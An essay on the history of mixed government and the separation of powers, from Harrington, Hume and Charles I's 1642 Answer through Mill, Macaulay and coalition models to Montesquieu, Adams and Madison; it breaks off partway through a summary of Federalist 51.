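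The senators also decide what the assembly can vote on. Hume considered *Oceana* the only valuable model of a republic yet offered, but he thought this power left the people without enough security for their liberty. A British king could reject a bill only after Parliament had debated and passed it, when few kings would dare. If he could have stopped bills from reaching Parliament, Hume says, he would have been an absolute monarch. Oceana's Senate has this stronger kind of veto. Hume thought it especially dangerous because excessive power usually comes from a failure to correct old abuses, and senators who benefit from an abuse can decline to propose a remedy. O'Brien's claim that the Senate would have no check on the assembly is true only of proposals the Senate has already sent to it.

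Harrington lets citizens bring suggestions, in person or by anonymous letter, to an academy run by twelve members of the Senate's councils, but these senators choose which ones to pass on. Hume's plan goes further, because ten of the hundred senators, or any five of the hundred counties, can send the people's representatives a bill that the senate has rejected. The representatives debate in their own counties because Hume thinks a thousand people debating in one room would become disorderly.

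Oceana's Senate and assembly might also collude. They could agree on a law that harms servants, who have no vote for either body, just as two girls who trust each other could share a cake that belongs to someone else. Senators could also try to trade favours for deputies' votes. Harrington's arrangements make this difficult, since there are 1,050 deputies, a third of them leave each year, and a secret ballot prevents a senator from checking how a deputy voted. The arrangements do much less to prevent a harmful law that both bodies already want.

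Hume worried more about senators combining with one another. He proposed a "court of competitors" made up of defeated candidates who had won more than a third of the votes. These members would have a strong motive to look for faults, and they could accuse senators of wrongdoing and appeal to the people if the senate acquitted them.

### Social groups and separate tasks

Harrington describes his three bodies in the language of the mixed constitution. The Senate represents aristocracy, the assembly democracy and the magistracy monarchy. He also gives each a different task (proposing, deciding and executing), so he belongs to the separation of powers tradition as well. O'Brien reports that J. G. A. Pocock and other historians have read him as a supporter of mixed government in the style of Polybius, or of an aristocratic version of it. O'Brien instead emphasises the newer elements, especially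 two elected chambers with different functions.

Oceana fits neither design exactly. Its senators hold office by election rather than inheritance, so the Senate does not belong to an estate. Its magistrates have a monarch's executive role but no veto over laws. The separation of functions is also incomplete. Harrington's main division, between proposing and deciding, falls within lawmaking, and the senators who propose the laws also run much of the executive. The strategus belongs to both branches, which Vile's rule on the separation of persons would forbid.

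### Is there a natural aristocracy?

Harrington thinks the Senate should lead the debate because every group of people contains a "natural aristocracy". He says the wiser third will show themselves in conversation and the rest will follow them willingly. He offers no evidence that the proportion is a third. It is plausible that some people in a group of twenty will know more than others and that the rest will notice, but people can also mistake confidence or eloquence for wisdom. Harrington knew this, and O'Brien quotes his complaint that the "glib tongues" of demagogues and grandees had led the English astray.

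Wealth makes the claim harder to test, because the six who seem wisest may just be those who had time to study. Harrington says that senators should owe their places to their abilities and not only to the size of their estates, but he also values the gentry for their education and leisure, which their estates paid for.

Hume agreed with Harrington that a government needs a senate for its wisdom and the people for their honesty. But he thought large assemblies behaved badly mainly because foolish ideas spread from one member to the next. He expected good sense to usually win if they met in small groups, even if every member were only of middling ability. He also thought that rotation wasted talent by forcing able men out of office at intervals. Bentham rejected second chambers altogether. In O'Brien's account, he believed an elected assembly could find the common interest by itself, and he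 attributed the authority of second chambers to prejudice and blind custom.

Harrington could give up his claim that a natural aristocracy is wiser and keep most of his argument for two bodies. Six men chosen by lot would still have a reason to serve themselves if they could both propose and pass laws. He needs that claim only to explain why one small group should propose all the laws.

### When wealth is not land

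John Adams considered Harrington's principle as infallible in politics as the equality of action and reaction in mechanics. Harrington himself allowed an exception. He thought money was usually too mobile, or "upon the wing", to support a government, but that it could do so in trading states with little land, such as Holland and Genoa. This exception suggests the more general principle that power follows whatever kind of wealth feeds people and pays soldiers. It also shows a gap in the agrarian law. If England grew rich through trade, every landowner could obey the limit on landholding while power passed to merchants and bankers.

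In *Whether the British Government inclines more to Absolute Monarchy* (1741), Hume accepts that property greatly influences power but denies that the larger share always wins. A hundred people with £1,000 a year each will mostly spend it on servants and tradesmen, who feel they have earned their pay. One person with £100,000 a year can make many others dependent on him through favours, and still more through the hope of favours. Hume says that Crassus, a Roman of no great talent, could rival Pompey and Caesar through his wealth alone. The Medici became masters of Florence with a fortune that was probably small compared with the city's combined wealth. If Hume is right, one person may be able to dominate a country with far less than three-quarters of its property.

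Britain in Hume's time also had the tax-funded government that Harrington thought could not last. Hume estimates that the Crown had nearly £3 million a year at its disposal, more than a thirtieth of the kingdom's income, and that part of this paid for posts in the army and navy. Property owners still had some leverage because the Commons had to grant the taxes, but that leverage depended on the Commons' legal right to refuse as well as on the owners' property.

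Harrington's best-known prediction failed. He had argued that England could not sustain a monarchy without a strong nobility, but Charles II took the throne in 1660, four years after *Oceana* appeared. Harrington was undeterred and told friends that even a Parliament of royalists would turn republican within seven years if its members were men of property. Parliament did not turn republican, and Hume observed about eighty years later that the monarchy had continued on the same footing as before.

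Yet the House of Commons did become more powerful, much as Harrington's theory would suggest. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), Hume explains how both things could happen. He argues that all governments rest on opinion, including people's beliefs about who has a right to rule, and that the balance of power can differ from the balance of property for several ages. A rich group with no place in the constitution has no accepted excuse for claiming authority, and people attached to their old government will not support its claim. But if the constitution gives such a group even a small share of power, the group can gradually enlarge it, as the Commons did. On this view, widespread ownership of land or AI capital would not give people power unless they also had some recognised part in government.

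## King, Lords and Commons, and the objection that two will combine against the third

Hume thought the English Commons had grown strong by enlarging a small legal share of power. Admirers of the constitution believed that its three parts, King, Lords and Commons, could stop any one of them from growing too strong. Charles I gave one of the best-known versions of this argument shortly before the civil war, in *His Majesties Answer to the Nineteen Propositions of Both Houses of Parliament*. In June 1642 the two Houses had demanded a veto over his choice of ministers and senior judges, and control of the militia and forts. He refused because the demands would have reduced a king of England to "a duke of Venice", a figurehead.

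### The King's Answer of 1642

Charles gave each simple form of government one characteristic good and one characteristic ill:

| | Good | Ill |
|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | Unites the nation under one head against invasion and revolt | Tyranny |
| Aristocracy | Brings the ablest people together to advise | Faction and division |
| Democracy | Liberty, and the courage and industry that come from it | Tumults, violence and licence |

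Charles claimed that England had all the goods and none of the ills, as long as the three estates stayed in balance. He certainly wanted to make power more effective as well as to prevent its abuse. Morrow (1998), in *Mixed Government, Balanced Constitutions and the Separation of Powers*, observes that theories of this kind often have both aims.

All three estates made the laws, but only the King governed under them. He made war and peace, appointed officers, judges and commanders, created peers and granted pardons. Charles expected these powers to prevent faction by making the great nobles respect him, and to prevent riots by making the people fear him. The Commons could respond to a king who abused these powers, because they alone could propose taxes and could impeach ministers who had broken the law on his orders. But the Commons were "never intended for any share in government", or for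 choosing the people who governed.

Charles called the Lords, as judges, "an excellent screen and bank between the prince and people", using "bank" in the sense of a flood embankment. They were to help the King and the people each resist encroachment by the other. Polybius had described Sparta's elders as having much the same role.

Charles also predicted that if the Houses got their way and the Crown lost its powers, the Lords would probably lose theirs too, until the Commons held all the power. The Commons, too numerous to manage affairs of state, would hand the work to a small committee. Eventually the common people would notice that all this had been "done by them, but not for them", and they would overthrow the Commons and take power for themselves.

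### Blackstone and De Lolme

A century later this defence had become standard legal doctrine. In *Blackstone on the Constitution*, a set of extracts from his *Commentaries*, Blackstone argues that the King needs a veto because the two Houses would otherwise gradually take over his executive powers. His example is the Long Parliament, which passed many good laws while it acted with the King's consent. Once the Houses began to legislate alone, they soon took over the administration too, and their rule was more oppressive than the one they had set out to reform. The example is awkward because Charles did have a veto in 1642, and the Houses got round it by issuing ordinances without his assent.

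Blackstone compares King, Lords and Commons to forces in mechanics, which together push a machine in a direction that none would have taken alone. He calls this direction the true line of the community's liberty and happiness. The comparison supports only the claim that the three produce a compromise, because forces combine in the same way whether or not the result is good for anyone. Forces can also cancel out, which would leave the machine still.

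Jean-Louis De Lolme, a lawyer from Geneva, gave a more careful argument in *The Constitution of England* (1771). He thought the lawmaking power had to be divided, because a single legislature can drop at any time the rules it makes to restrain itself. But he thought the executive was easier to restrain when one person held it. When the parts of a divided legislature disagree, the law stays as it was, whereas the parts of a divided executive may fight.

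De Lolme also expected the people's leaders to stay loyal to them. In Rome, he thought, those leaders could hope to share the nobles' power and so had a motive to desert the people. In England nobody could become king by winning over a crowd, so members of the Commons had a lasting interest in limiting a power they could never hold. This argument is good for the Crown itself but weaker for its powers, because an ambitious member could become a minister, as Robert Walpole did, and run the executive on the King's behalf.

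The eighteenth-century argument comes down to a few premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever holds unchecked power will eventually abuse it.
2. The King, the Lords and the Commons have different interests.
3. The law stays as it is unless all three agree to change it.
4. Each will refuse a change that would take away its own rights.
5. So none of them can lawfully gain unchecked power, and any new law must be one that all three can accept.

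Many writers added that a mixture would also combine the virtues of its parts. The conclusion about unchecked power does not depend on this.

### Who decides a final dispute?

The French jurist Jean Bodin had rejected the idea of a mixed constitution in the sixteenth century. Malcolm (1999) explains in *Malcolm on the English Revolution Part 1* that Bodin held sovereignty to be absolute and indivisible, and that its main mark was the power to make law for subjects without their consent. A combination of monarchy, aristocracy and democracy was therefore "impossible and contradictory, and cannot even be imagined". In his view the English king held all the sovereignty, and the estates in Parliament were only witnesses.

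Members of Parliament knew of this argument and disliked it. In 1628 the Lords wanted the Petition of Right, a statement of the subject's liberties, to include a clause preserving the King's "sovereign power". John Alford asked what the phrase meant, since Bodin had said such power was free from any condition. The jurist Edward Coke warned that the clause would overthrow the whole petition, and the Lords gave way. Malcolm thinks the English knew they were confused about sovereignty but found this tolerable until the war.

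Blackstone agrees with Bodin that every government must contain an absolute power somewhere, but he places it in Parliament, by which he means the King, Lords and Commons together. Parliament can change the succession, the established religion and even the constitution. This answers Bodin as far as lawmaking goes, because a body whose three parts must all consent can still have unlimited authority when they do. Vile says that Bentham and the jurist John Austin later used the doctrine of undivided sovereignty, once held mainly by absolutists, to promote reform.

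Thomas Hobbes made a better objection in *De Cive* (1642), where he argued that subjects gain nothing when several parties share sovereignty. If the parties agree, they have as much power over their subjects as one man would, and if they disagree, there is civil war. Hobbes leaves out the case in which they disagree and the law stays the same, which is how a veto usually works. If the Lords reject a bill, nobody needs a judge to decide who was right, because the old law remains in force.

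That only works when everyone agrees on what the old law is and can wait. In 1642 the King and the Houses each claimed the legal right to control the militia. Somebody had to command an army because of a rebellion in Ireland, so they could not leave the question open for long. The courts could not settle it, because Charles could dismiss his judges at will. Malcolm quotes the jurist John Selden's remark that "what Judges can be made to do we know".

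Philip Hunton, a clergyman who took Parliament's side, defended England's government as a genuine mixture in *A Treatise of Monarchy* (1643). But he admitted that if any one estate had the right to settle a fundamental dispute among the three, it would be absolute. So, in the words Malcolm quotes, "if the nondecision be tolerable, it must remain undecided". If it was not, each person should support the side he judged to stand for the public good.

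Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who derived the authority of kings from that of fathers, replied to Hunton in *Observations Concerning the Original and Various Forms of Government* that this made every man his own judge and would end in anarchy. Filmer is right that Hunton offers no legal remedy, but a single sovereign would not remove the problem. When two claimants each say they are the rightful king, their subjects and soldiers must decide whom to obey, just as Hunton's citizens must. A mixed constitution has the real disadvantage that such a dispute can start in more places, though most disagreements between King, Lords and Commons ended with a bill that failed.

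### Do the vices combine as well?

Blackstone credited monarchy with power, aristocracy with wisdom and democracy with goodness, and believed that the British constitution united all three. Jeremy Bentham attacked this view in his first book, *A Fragment on Government* (1776). Gray's encyclopedia entry *Fragment on Government* lists mixed government among the myths that Bentham thought Blackstone was perpetuating.

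Bentham turned Blackstone's claim into a mock proof in algebra. In it, one man has strength but neither wisdom nor honesty, a thousand men have only wisdom, and a million have only honesty. Adding these merits and ignoring what each lacks proves the British government perfect. Bentham then pointed out that adding the defects and ignoring the merits would just as easily prove it all-weak, all-foolish and all-knavish.

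Bentham's joke shows that the virtues of the parts don't automatically add up. The effect of a mixture depends on how its parts make decisions, and under the British rule each part could stop a bill. Suppose that each part accepts 50% of harmful bills and 90% of useful ones, and that the three judge independently. Then only 12.5% of harmful bills pass (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), compared with about 73% of useful ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), even if no part is especially wise or honest.

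Requiring all three parts to agree also defeats more than a quarter of the useful bills, including some that would repeal bad old laws. Whether the requirement is still worthwhile depends on whether new laws or existing ones are the greater danger to a country. Bentham, who wanted to reform nearly all of English law, had good reason to think it was not. The calculation no longer holds if one part can tell another how to vote.

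### Buying the Commons

Thomas Paine, the English radical who wrote *Common Sense* (1776) for American readers, thought this was what happened in Britain. He argued that the Crown gave out so many paid posts and pensions that it controlled the Commons, which made the supposed balance a farce. He compared the constitution to a machine in which the heaviest weight governs and the other parts can at most slow it down. In *Rights of Man*, he later added that nobody is responsible for anything in a mixed government, because the parts cover for one another.

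Blackstone knew about the danger and lists the laws that protected elections from outside pressure, including one that required soldiers to move at least two miles from the place of voting. Anyone who gave or took a bribe for a vote faced a fine of £500. He admits that bribery was nonetheless widespread, and says that only the "resolution and integrity" to enforce the laws was lacking. He even defends the property qualification for voters on the grounds that people in great poverty had "no will of their own", so giving them votes would in effect give more votes to the rich men they depended on.

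Hume had already defended the Crown's influence in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). He thought the Commons were potentially the strongest part of the government, because they controlled taxation and the King hardly dared to use his veto. He argued that they had not taken all the power because, although the House as a body would gain from weakening the Crown, many of its members wanted posts that only the Crown could give. Hume wrote that people could call this influence corruption, but that some degree of it was necessary to preserve the mixed government.

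On this view the balance now depends on the Crown's patronage rather than on three estates with resources of their own. The Crown needs enough jobs to give away to restrain the Commons but not enough to control them, and Hume could not say exactly how many that was. Events fit his account better than Paine's, because the Crown did not always control the Commons. The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay described some examples in an 1829 review. The Commons drove Walpole from office despite all his patronage. In 1784 George III kept William Pitt in office against a majority of the Commons, but in 1804 the fear of defeat in Parliament made the same king part with his favourite minister.

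Paine also complained that hereditary kings and lords had no right to check anyone. Since they did not depend on the people, he argued, they could contribute nothing to the people's freedom. He found it absurd that the Commons could check the King by refusing him money while the King could check the Commons by refusing their bills, since the first power implied that the Commons were wiser than the King and the second implied the reverse.

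The absurdity disappears if neither the King nor the Commons is supposed to be wiser. Two business partners may both have to sign every cheque, which protects each of them even if they are equally dishonest. Paine's point about right is harder to answer. A duke's veto might block a bad law, but that does not explain why he should have one and his tenant should not. Defenders of the Lords could say that a man who holds his seat for life has less to fear from the Crown than a member of the Commons who needs a post. But the King chose the bishops and could create new peers, so the Lords' independence had limits.

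### Mill's objection and Macaulay's reply

Paine assumed that one part would dominate the others. James Mill, a Scottish philosopher and follower of Bentham, thought two of them would combine against the third. He made the argument in *Government*, an 1820 article for a supplement to the *Encyclopædia Britannica*.

Mill argues that government is needed because people will take what they want from anyone weaker. Rulers are no different, and their desire for wealth and power has no limit, so each of the three parties will take as much as it can. "Any two of them by combining may swallow up the third", and Mill sees strong motives for doing so and none against it. He thinks the king and the nobles will combine against the people, because the people want neither to have any power or wealth at the people's expense, so neither can gain by allying with them.

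A mixture of only two parties would not last either. If one is stronger, it will take from the other until it has everything. Exact equality is almost infinitely unlikely, and even if it existed, each side would overrate itself and go to war.

Macaulay's 1829 review, reprinted in the 1860 collection *Critical, Historical, and Miscellaneous Essays*, mocked Mill for deducing politics from a few assumptions about human nature while ignoring history. It also contains several replies to the argument that two branches will combine against the third. One is that if every law needs the consent of all three branches, each has a veto, and two cannot lawfully take anything from the third, because "in politics two is not always the double of one". A single juror can likewise hold out against eleven. Only physical force could overcome such a veto, and no form of government is safe from force.

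The reply about the veto is weaker than Macaulay suggests. He himself mentions that Queen Anne replaced a ministry that had a majority in both Houses by dissolving Parliament at the right moment and creating twelve Tory peers. The Lords kept their legal veto, but the Queen had changed the membership of their House.

Macaulay's objection to Mill's account of interests is stronger. Mill says that a king and an aristocracy who share power will fight until one has taken all of it. A page later he says that they will combine against the people because their interests agree. To make both claims, Mill would have to show that a king is always more opposed to the people than to the nobles, and he does not try. Kings and nobles have each often sided with the people against the other.

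Macaulay also explains why such alliances fail. If two of three parties join forces, it soon becomes clear which will gain more. The other then grows jealous, changes sides and makes its former ally give back what it has taken. He cites Henry VIII, who shifted his support between the King of France and the Emperor Charles V.

Mill answered Macaulay indirectly. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2014), an online discussion of Mill's politics, says he was pleased when the Whig writer James Mackintosh borrowed Macaulay's criticisms in a book, because he could then answer both men at once. Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, was not satisfied with the answer. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that his father should have said he was arguing for parliamentary reform, not writing a scientific treatise, but had instead treated Macaulay's case as an attack on reason itself.

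### Strengths of 3, 4 and 5

*Coalition Formation in Non-democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, analyses alliances like the jealous ones Macaulay described. In the simplest version of their model, each party has a fixed amount of strength. Any group with more than half of the total can expel the rest, who lose their strength and never return. The survivors can then do the same to one another, and no party can make a binding promise. Each party wants to remain to the end and would rather share power with weak partners than strong ones.

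Suppose the three parties have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so nobody has more than half alone, but any two do together:

| Allies | After they expel the third party |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | The 4 has more than half of 7 and expels the 3 |
| 3 and 5 | The 5 has more than half of 8 and expels the 3 |
| 4 and 5 | The 5 has more than half of 9 and expels the 4 |

If two of the three parties combined to remove the third, the weaker of the two would be the next to go. It can see this coming, so it refuses to join, and all three parties stay. This follows from Mill's own view that two unequal parties cannot share power because the stronger will take everything.

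Now suppose the three parties have strengths of 3, 4 and 8. The strongest can expel both of the others, because even together they have only 7. With unequal strengths, then, the balance holds only if the strongest party is weaker than the other two combined.

Equality between two parties can endanger the third. If the strengths are 4, 4 and 5, the two weaker parties can safely combine against the strongest, because afterwards each has exactly half of the remaining strength and neither can expel the other. Mill thought equal power was almost impossible, and in this model its rarity helps to protect the third party.

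Mill's own remedy looks very much like the case in which the three powers have strengths of 3, 4 and 8. He wanted a representative assembly strong enough to defeat the king and the aristocracy even if they united, so it would need neither of them. He relied on short terms of office to keep its members' interests the same as the people's. Liberty Fund includes the criticism that nobody can give everyone in a free society the same interests. Macaulay asked what would stop the members from voting themselves ten years in office instead of one. Parliament had done something similar in 1716, when it extended its own maximum term from three years to seven.

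### What the model assumes

The weaker ally will refuse to combine against the third power only if it knows that it is weaker. Mill thought people habitually overrate their own advantages, and a power with a strength of 4 that believes its strength is 6 will join one with a strength of 5. Strength is also hard to measure. Hume, in an essay reprinted in the course reader *Week 4*, denied that the Commons carried the weight of all the property and power they represented, although most writers had assumed they did.

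The model also requires each party to act as one, an assumption Mill noticed in the balance theory itself. In 1642 both Houses split. Many peers and a large minority of the Commons left Westminster to join the King, and the rest fought him. Charles had warned the Lords that they would be next, and he was largely right. After the army had removed its opponents from the Commons, the remaining members put him on trial in January 1649, although the remaining Lords refused to agree to it. The Commons abolished the House of Lords within two months of his execution. By then the army was a fourth party, stronger than the Commons it served, and in 1653 it expelled them too. The weaker allies were in as much danger as the model implies, but the danger did not stop them from joining the war.

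The evidence from modern dictatorships is also mixed. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on such regimes, reports that many are ruled by factions that cannot defeat each other rather than by one unconstrained person. This looks like the case of 3, 4 and 5. The survey also cites the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. So allies do turn on each other, as the model requires, but plenty of people join a ruling group anyway. Some probably misjudge the risk, and others may think a few years in power are worth it.

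The assumption that allies cannot bind themselves matters most for Mill's objection. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) assumes instead that once a coalition has signed an agreement, its members act as a single player and never change the division of the gains they fixed at signing. Under that rule the 4 would have nothing to fear from the 5, and any of the three pairs could form. If allies divide the gains in proportion to their strength, the 3 and the 4 will choose each other and expel the 5, the strongest party. The 3 gets three-sevenths with the 4 but only three-eighths with the 5, and the 4 gets four-sevenths with the 3 but only four-ninths with the 5.

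Real allies cannot usually sign such a contract, but they can make betrayal harder. Suppose that expelling someone takes more than 60 percent of the remaining strength instead of half, perhaps because each party has castles that are easy to defend. The 4 and the 5 together have 75 percent, enough to expel the 3. The 5 then has only 56 percent of the remaining strength and cannot expel the 4. The 4 can therefore join safely, and Mill's prediction comes true because the allies are better protected from each other.

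A king and his nobles often had ties that protected an alliance between them. Their families intermarried, the king needed the nobles to govern the counties, and the nobles needed him for titles and offices. Mill's fear that the two would form a lasting alliance was reasonable wherever such ties were strong, though his argument did not prove that they always would.

In Britain, the aristocracy eventually lost its veto. After the Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909, the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, obtained a promise from George V to create enough new peers to outvote them if necessary. In 1911 the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114 and accepted a law that allowed them only to delay most bills. Formally, the Crown and the Commons had combined against the Lords. But the King was acting on the advice of ministers who depended on the Commons, so by then the case was closer to one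 in which a single power outweighs the other two combined.

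## Division by function, and how offices replaced estates

In 1649 England executed Charles I and, a few weeks later, abolished the House of Lords, so it no longer had three estates to balance. Anyone who still wanted to limit the government had to divide it some other way. The journalist Marchamont Nedham divided it by function. *A True State of the Case of the Commonwealth* (1654), a defence of Cromwell's first constitution which contemporaries attributed to him, argues that the people who make the laws must not also carry them out. It calls an assembly that does both worse than a single tyrant, because its many members can more easily escape responsibility. *Separation of Powers* finds a similar concern in Nedham's 1656 book, which argues that a clear line between the two functions shows whom to blame when a policy fails. The constitution itself contained few checks. Cromwell could delay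 a bill for only twenty days, and he and Parliament could not govern without each other but never found a way to work together. A more monarchical constitution replaced it in 1657.

### Montesquieu's functions and Montesquieu's nobles

About ninety years later, Montesquieu, a French nobleman and former judge, again linked the functions of government to the social estates. In *Of the Constitution of England*, the sixth chapter of Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he first names three functions of government: making laws, executing them and judging. He then defines political liberty as the peace of mind that comes from believing oneself safe, and says a government provides it when nobody needs to fear anybody else.

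He argues that protecting this liberty requires keeping the three functions separate. A king or senate that both makes and executes the laws may pass tyrannical ones to enforce them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over people's lives, since he can change the law to suit the case, and one who also holds executive power can use force against the people he tries. He warns that "there would be an end of every thing" if one man or one body exercised all three powers.

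Up to this point, Montesquieu's argument is about the functions of government, and it would apply even to a country without classes. He then turns to the nobles. Every state, he says, has some people who stand out by birth, riches or honours, and if they had one vote each like everyone else, "the common liberty would be their slavery". They would have no reason to defend the constitution, because most decisions would go against them. He therefore gives them a hereditary chamber that can stop the people's representatives, who can stop the nobles in return. The nobles' chamber may reject a tax proposal but not amend it, because someone might gain a great deal by corrupting the nobles on taxes.

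In Montesquieu's scheme, the king executes the laws because execution needs speed. He also has a veto, without which the legislature would soon strip him of his powers. The legislature may not halt the executive in the same way, but it can examine how ministers have carried out the laws and punish those who gave the king bad advice. It also grants taxes and the command of the army for only one year at a time, because a king with a permanent grant would no longer depend on the legislature.

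Montesquieu gives the power of judging to juries drawn from the people for short periods, so it belongs to no estate. The juries apply the letter of the law. People would fear the office but not any particular judge, and he calls the judicial power "in some measure, next to nothing".

He sees that powers which can all stop one another might reach a standstill, but he answers that events will force them to act together. He does not explain why events should produce agreement rather than a fight. The yearly grants partly explain it, since a king who refuses to compromise will run out of money.

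### Which came first, the job or the class?

One tradition, strongest among continental lawyers, reads the chapter as a theory of functions. Online Library of Liberty's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers*, which reproduces Vile's discussion, gives a careful version of this reading. Vile does not think Montesquieu held the pure doctrine, since Montesquieu plainly wanted vetoes and impeachments. But he points out how much Montesquieu rearranged the English theory. Montesquieu Makes the King a separate executive with a veto, where English writers had made him one of the three parts of the legislature. He also takes judging away from the Lords, except in special cases, and gives it to people who represent no class. In Vile's view, the classes still matter because their different interests make the checks work, but the separation of functions remains the foundation.

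The French jurist Charles Eisenmann argued in 1933 that Montesquieu cared much more about balancing classes than about separating functions. He pointed to the places where one branch does another's work. The king shares in lawmaking through his veto, and the legislature inspects the executive. The nobles' chamber acts as a court when the accused is a noble, when the law is too harsh and the sentence needs softening, and when the people's representatives impeach a minister. Eisenmann concluded that Montesquieu shared out the functions in order to balance the king, the nobility and the people.

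His best evidence is Montesquieu's passage on Venice. The Venetians had one institution to make laws, another to execute them and a third to judge. Montesquieu still complains that the magistrates in all three belonged "to the same body", the hereditary nobility, and so formed almost a single power.

A defender of the functional reading can partially reply that Venice had no real separation of persons, since all adult noblemen sat in the Great Council, including those who also sat in the senate. But Montesquieu does not complain about men holding two seats, and he would presumably have objected just as much if every nobleman had held only one. He does allow that the separate tribunals tempered one another a little and that the nobles sometimes disagreed. He thought division by function did some good in Venice, though not nearly enough.

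Eisenmann also relied on Montesquieu's vocabulary, taking *pouvoir* to mean a legal power and *puissance* a social force. This argument is less convincing. Vile notes that Montesquieu always calls the judicial function a *puissance*, and judging is the one function he gives to no social force.

The Marxist philosopher Althusser, in *Politics and History*, accepted Eisenmann's view that Montesquieu was balancing classes, and asked who gained from the balance. He found two combinations of power that Montesquieu forbids absolutely. The people's representatives must never take over the executive, and the king must never judge. Montesquieu is less alarmed by a king who both makes and executes the laws, since he says that most European kingdoms worked this way and had moderate governments. Althusser thought this arrangement suited the nobility, who would have a chamber of their own, judges of their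 own rank and protection from trial by the king. The king would get a class with good reason to defend him against a revolution.

Althusser is right about the pattern, but it has another explanation. Montesquieu distinguishes a moderate government from a free one. He says there can be no liberty when one person both makes and executes the laws, and he describes the European kingdoms only as moderate. Keeping the king out of the courts protects a baker accused of theft as well as a duke. Montesquieu probably did want to protect his own class, as the special court for nobles suggests, but most of his arguments about functions would hold whatever his class.

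Olivesi (2024), in *La séparation des pouvoirs. Aux origines d’un lieu commun*, sides with Eisenmann and Althusser and blames the functional reading of Montesquieu largely on the French Third Republic. The Republic's supporters wanted a respectable intellectual forerunner whom monarchists and moderate republicans could both accept, and a textbook by the jurist Adhémar Esmein presented Montesquieu as one. That may well explain why the reading became standard in French law schools, but the reading is older than the Third Republic. Virginia, Massachusetts and New Hampshire had all written an explicit separation of powers into their constitutions by 1784, when Americans cited Montesquieu more than any other political authority.

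The two readings are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Montesquieu uses functions to determine which jobs must be kept separate, and classes to explain why one body would resist another. A country without a king or nobles could easily copy his division of functions, but it would need another way to give each body a reason to resist the others.

### Adams's senate for the rich

The Americans had this problem after 1776. The legal scholar Dionne explains in *E Pluribus Unum* (2026) that the Crown had appointed the governor and the upper house in most colonies, so independence removed the source of authority for two of the three bodies that made laws. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina said that Britain had three orders of people but that "the U. States contain but one order", the commons.

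Many Americans still wanted the old arrangement. In *On the Present State of Affairs in America*, an essay of November 1776, a writer using the pen name Farmer described Americans as monarchical in spirit, because they had known only monarchy, and as too unequal in property for a simple republic. He wanted a single chief magistrate and "two orders in the body of legislation", all drawing their authority from the people alone. He did not say how the two orders would differ if the same people authorised both.

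John Adams's *Defence of the Constitutions of Government of the United States of America* (1787) replied to the French statesman Turgot, who had criticised the American states for copying England's separate bodies when they had no separate social orders to put in them. Adams argued that every society has an aristocracy, whether or not the law recognises one, because some people are richer, better connected or more talented than their neighbours, who tend to vote for them. In a single assembly, a few such men would soon lead the rest. Adams therefore wanted to put the most eminent of them in a senate, where they could serve the country and everybody could watch them. He called this "an ostracism", after the Athenian practice of banishing men who had become too powerful.

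The other chamber would represent the many. Adams expected two chambers alone to fight until one won, so he added an executive with an absolute veto, who could support the weaker chamber.

Adams had tried part of this as the main author of the Massachusetts constitution of 1780. A candidate for the lower house needed land worth £100 or other property worth £200. A senator needed £300 in land or £600 in other property, and a governor needed £1,000 in land. Districts received senators in proportion to the taxes they paid. But the property qualification for voters was the same in elections to both chambers, so a senator seeking re-election had to please many of the same people as a member of the lower house. The governor got a veto that two-thirds of each chamber could override, which was weaker than Adams wanted.

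### Centinel and Taylor reply

Centinel, the pen name of the Pennsylvanian Samuel Bryan, attacked Adams's theory in October 1787 while opposing the new federal Constitution. He thought it required three orders with equal power in the government, matching weight in society, and interests so distinct that no two would ever combine against the third. Centinel said that Adams had searched all of history without finding a single working example, and that even if someone built one, differences in talent and industry would upset the balance within a day. England at least had a real nobility, but he believed that even there public opinion was the only effective check on the government.

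Centinel wanted a single legislative chamber, with the executive and the courts separate from it. Voters would elect its members for short terms, and rotation would force them out of office. When something went wrong, voters would know whom to blame, whereas in a complicated government each part could blame another. This is close to Nedham's argument. Centinel acknowledges that the plan depends on a virtuous people and a fairly equal division of property. It also gives no protection to a minority whom the voters and their representatives both want to harm.

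John Taylor of Caroline, a Virginia planter, wrote the longest reply to Adams, *An Inquiry into the Principles and Policy of the Government of the United States* (1814). He denied that aristocracy was natural. Priests had once ruled through superstition and feudal lords through their monopoly of land, but printing, trade and the free sale of estates had destroyed both advantages. In his own time, Taylor feared an aristocracy of "paper and patronage", people who grew rich from public debt, bank charters and government jobs. He argued that because laws had created this aristocracy, better laws could abolish it, and that giving it a chamber would only make it permanent. Taylor wanted to divide power among offices and between the states and the Union, without dividing the nation itself.

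Adams, then in his late seventies, answered in a long series of letters. He defined an aristocrat as anyone who could command or influence any vote besides his own. This definition includes a popular preacher and an employer whose workers vote as he does.

Adams is more convincing on whether such people exist, and the bankers Taylor describes are a good example of them. But Taylor has a good reply to Adams's remedy. A senate confines the rich only if they lose their influence elsewhere when they enter it, and a wealthy senator keeps his money, his friends and his debtors, many of whom vote in elections for the other chamber.

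### Madison's substitute for class interest

James Madison also believed that a government needs rival interests inside it, but he thought offices could create them. He set out the argument in *Federalist* 51 (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote to persuade New York to ratify the Constitution. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials are ambitious, and written limits alone will not hold them. *Federalist* 48 calls such limits "parchment barriers".
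2. Each branch therefore needs a will of its own, so its members should depend as little as possible on the other branches for their appointments and pay.
3. All authority comes from the same people, but it can reach the branches through different channels. Voters would choose the House of Representatives, state legislatures the Senate, and special electors the president. Judges are an exception, because the president appoints them with the Senate's consent, but they serve for life and so soon stop depending on either.
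4. Each branch needs legal means of defending itself, such as the president's veto.
5. Officials will want to use these means, because the power of the office is also their own power. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition."
6. So if one branch tries to take over another's powers, the officials there will resist.

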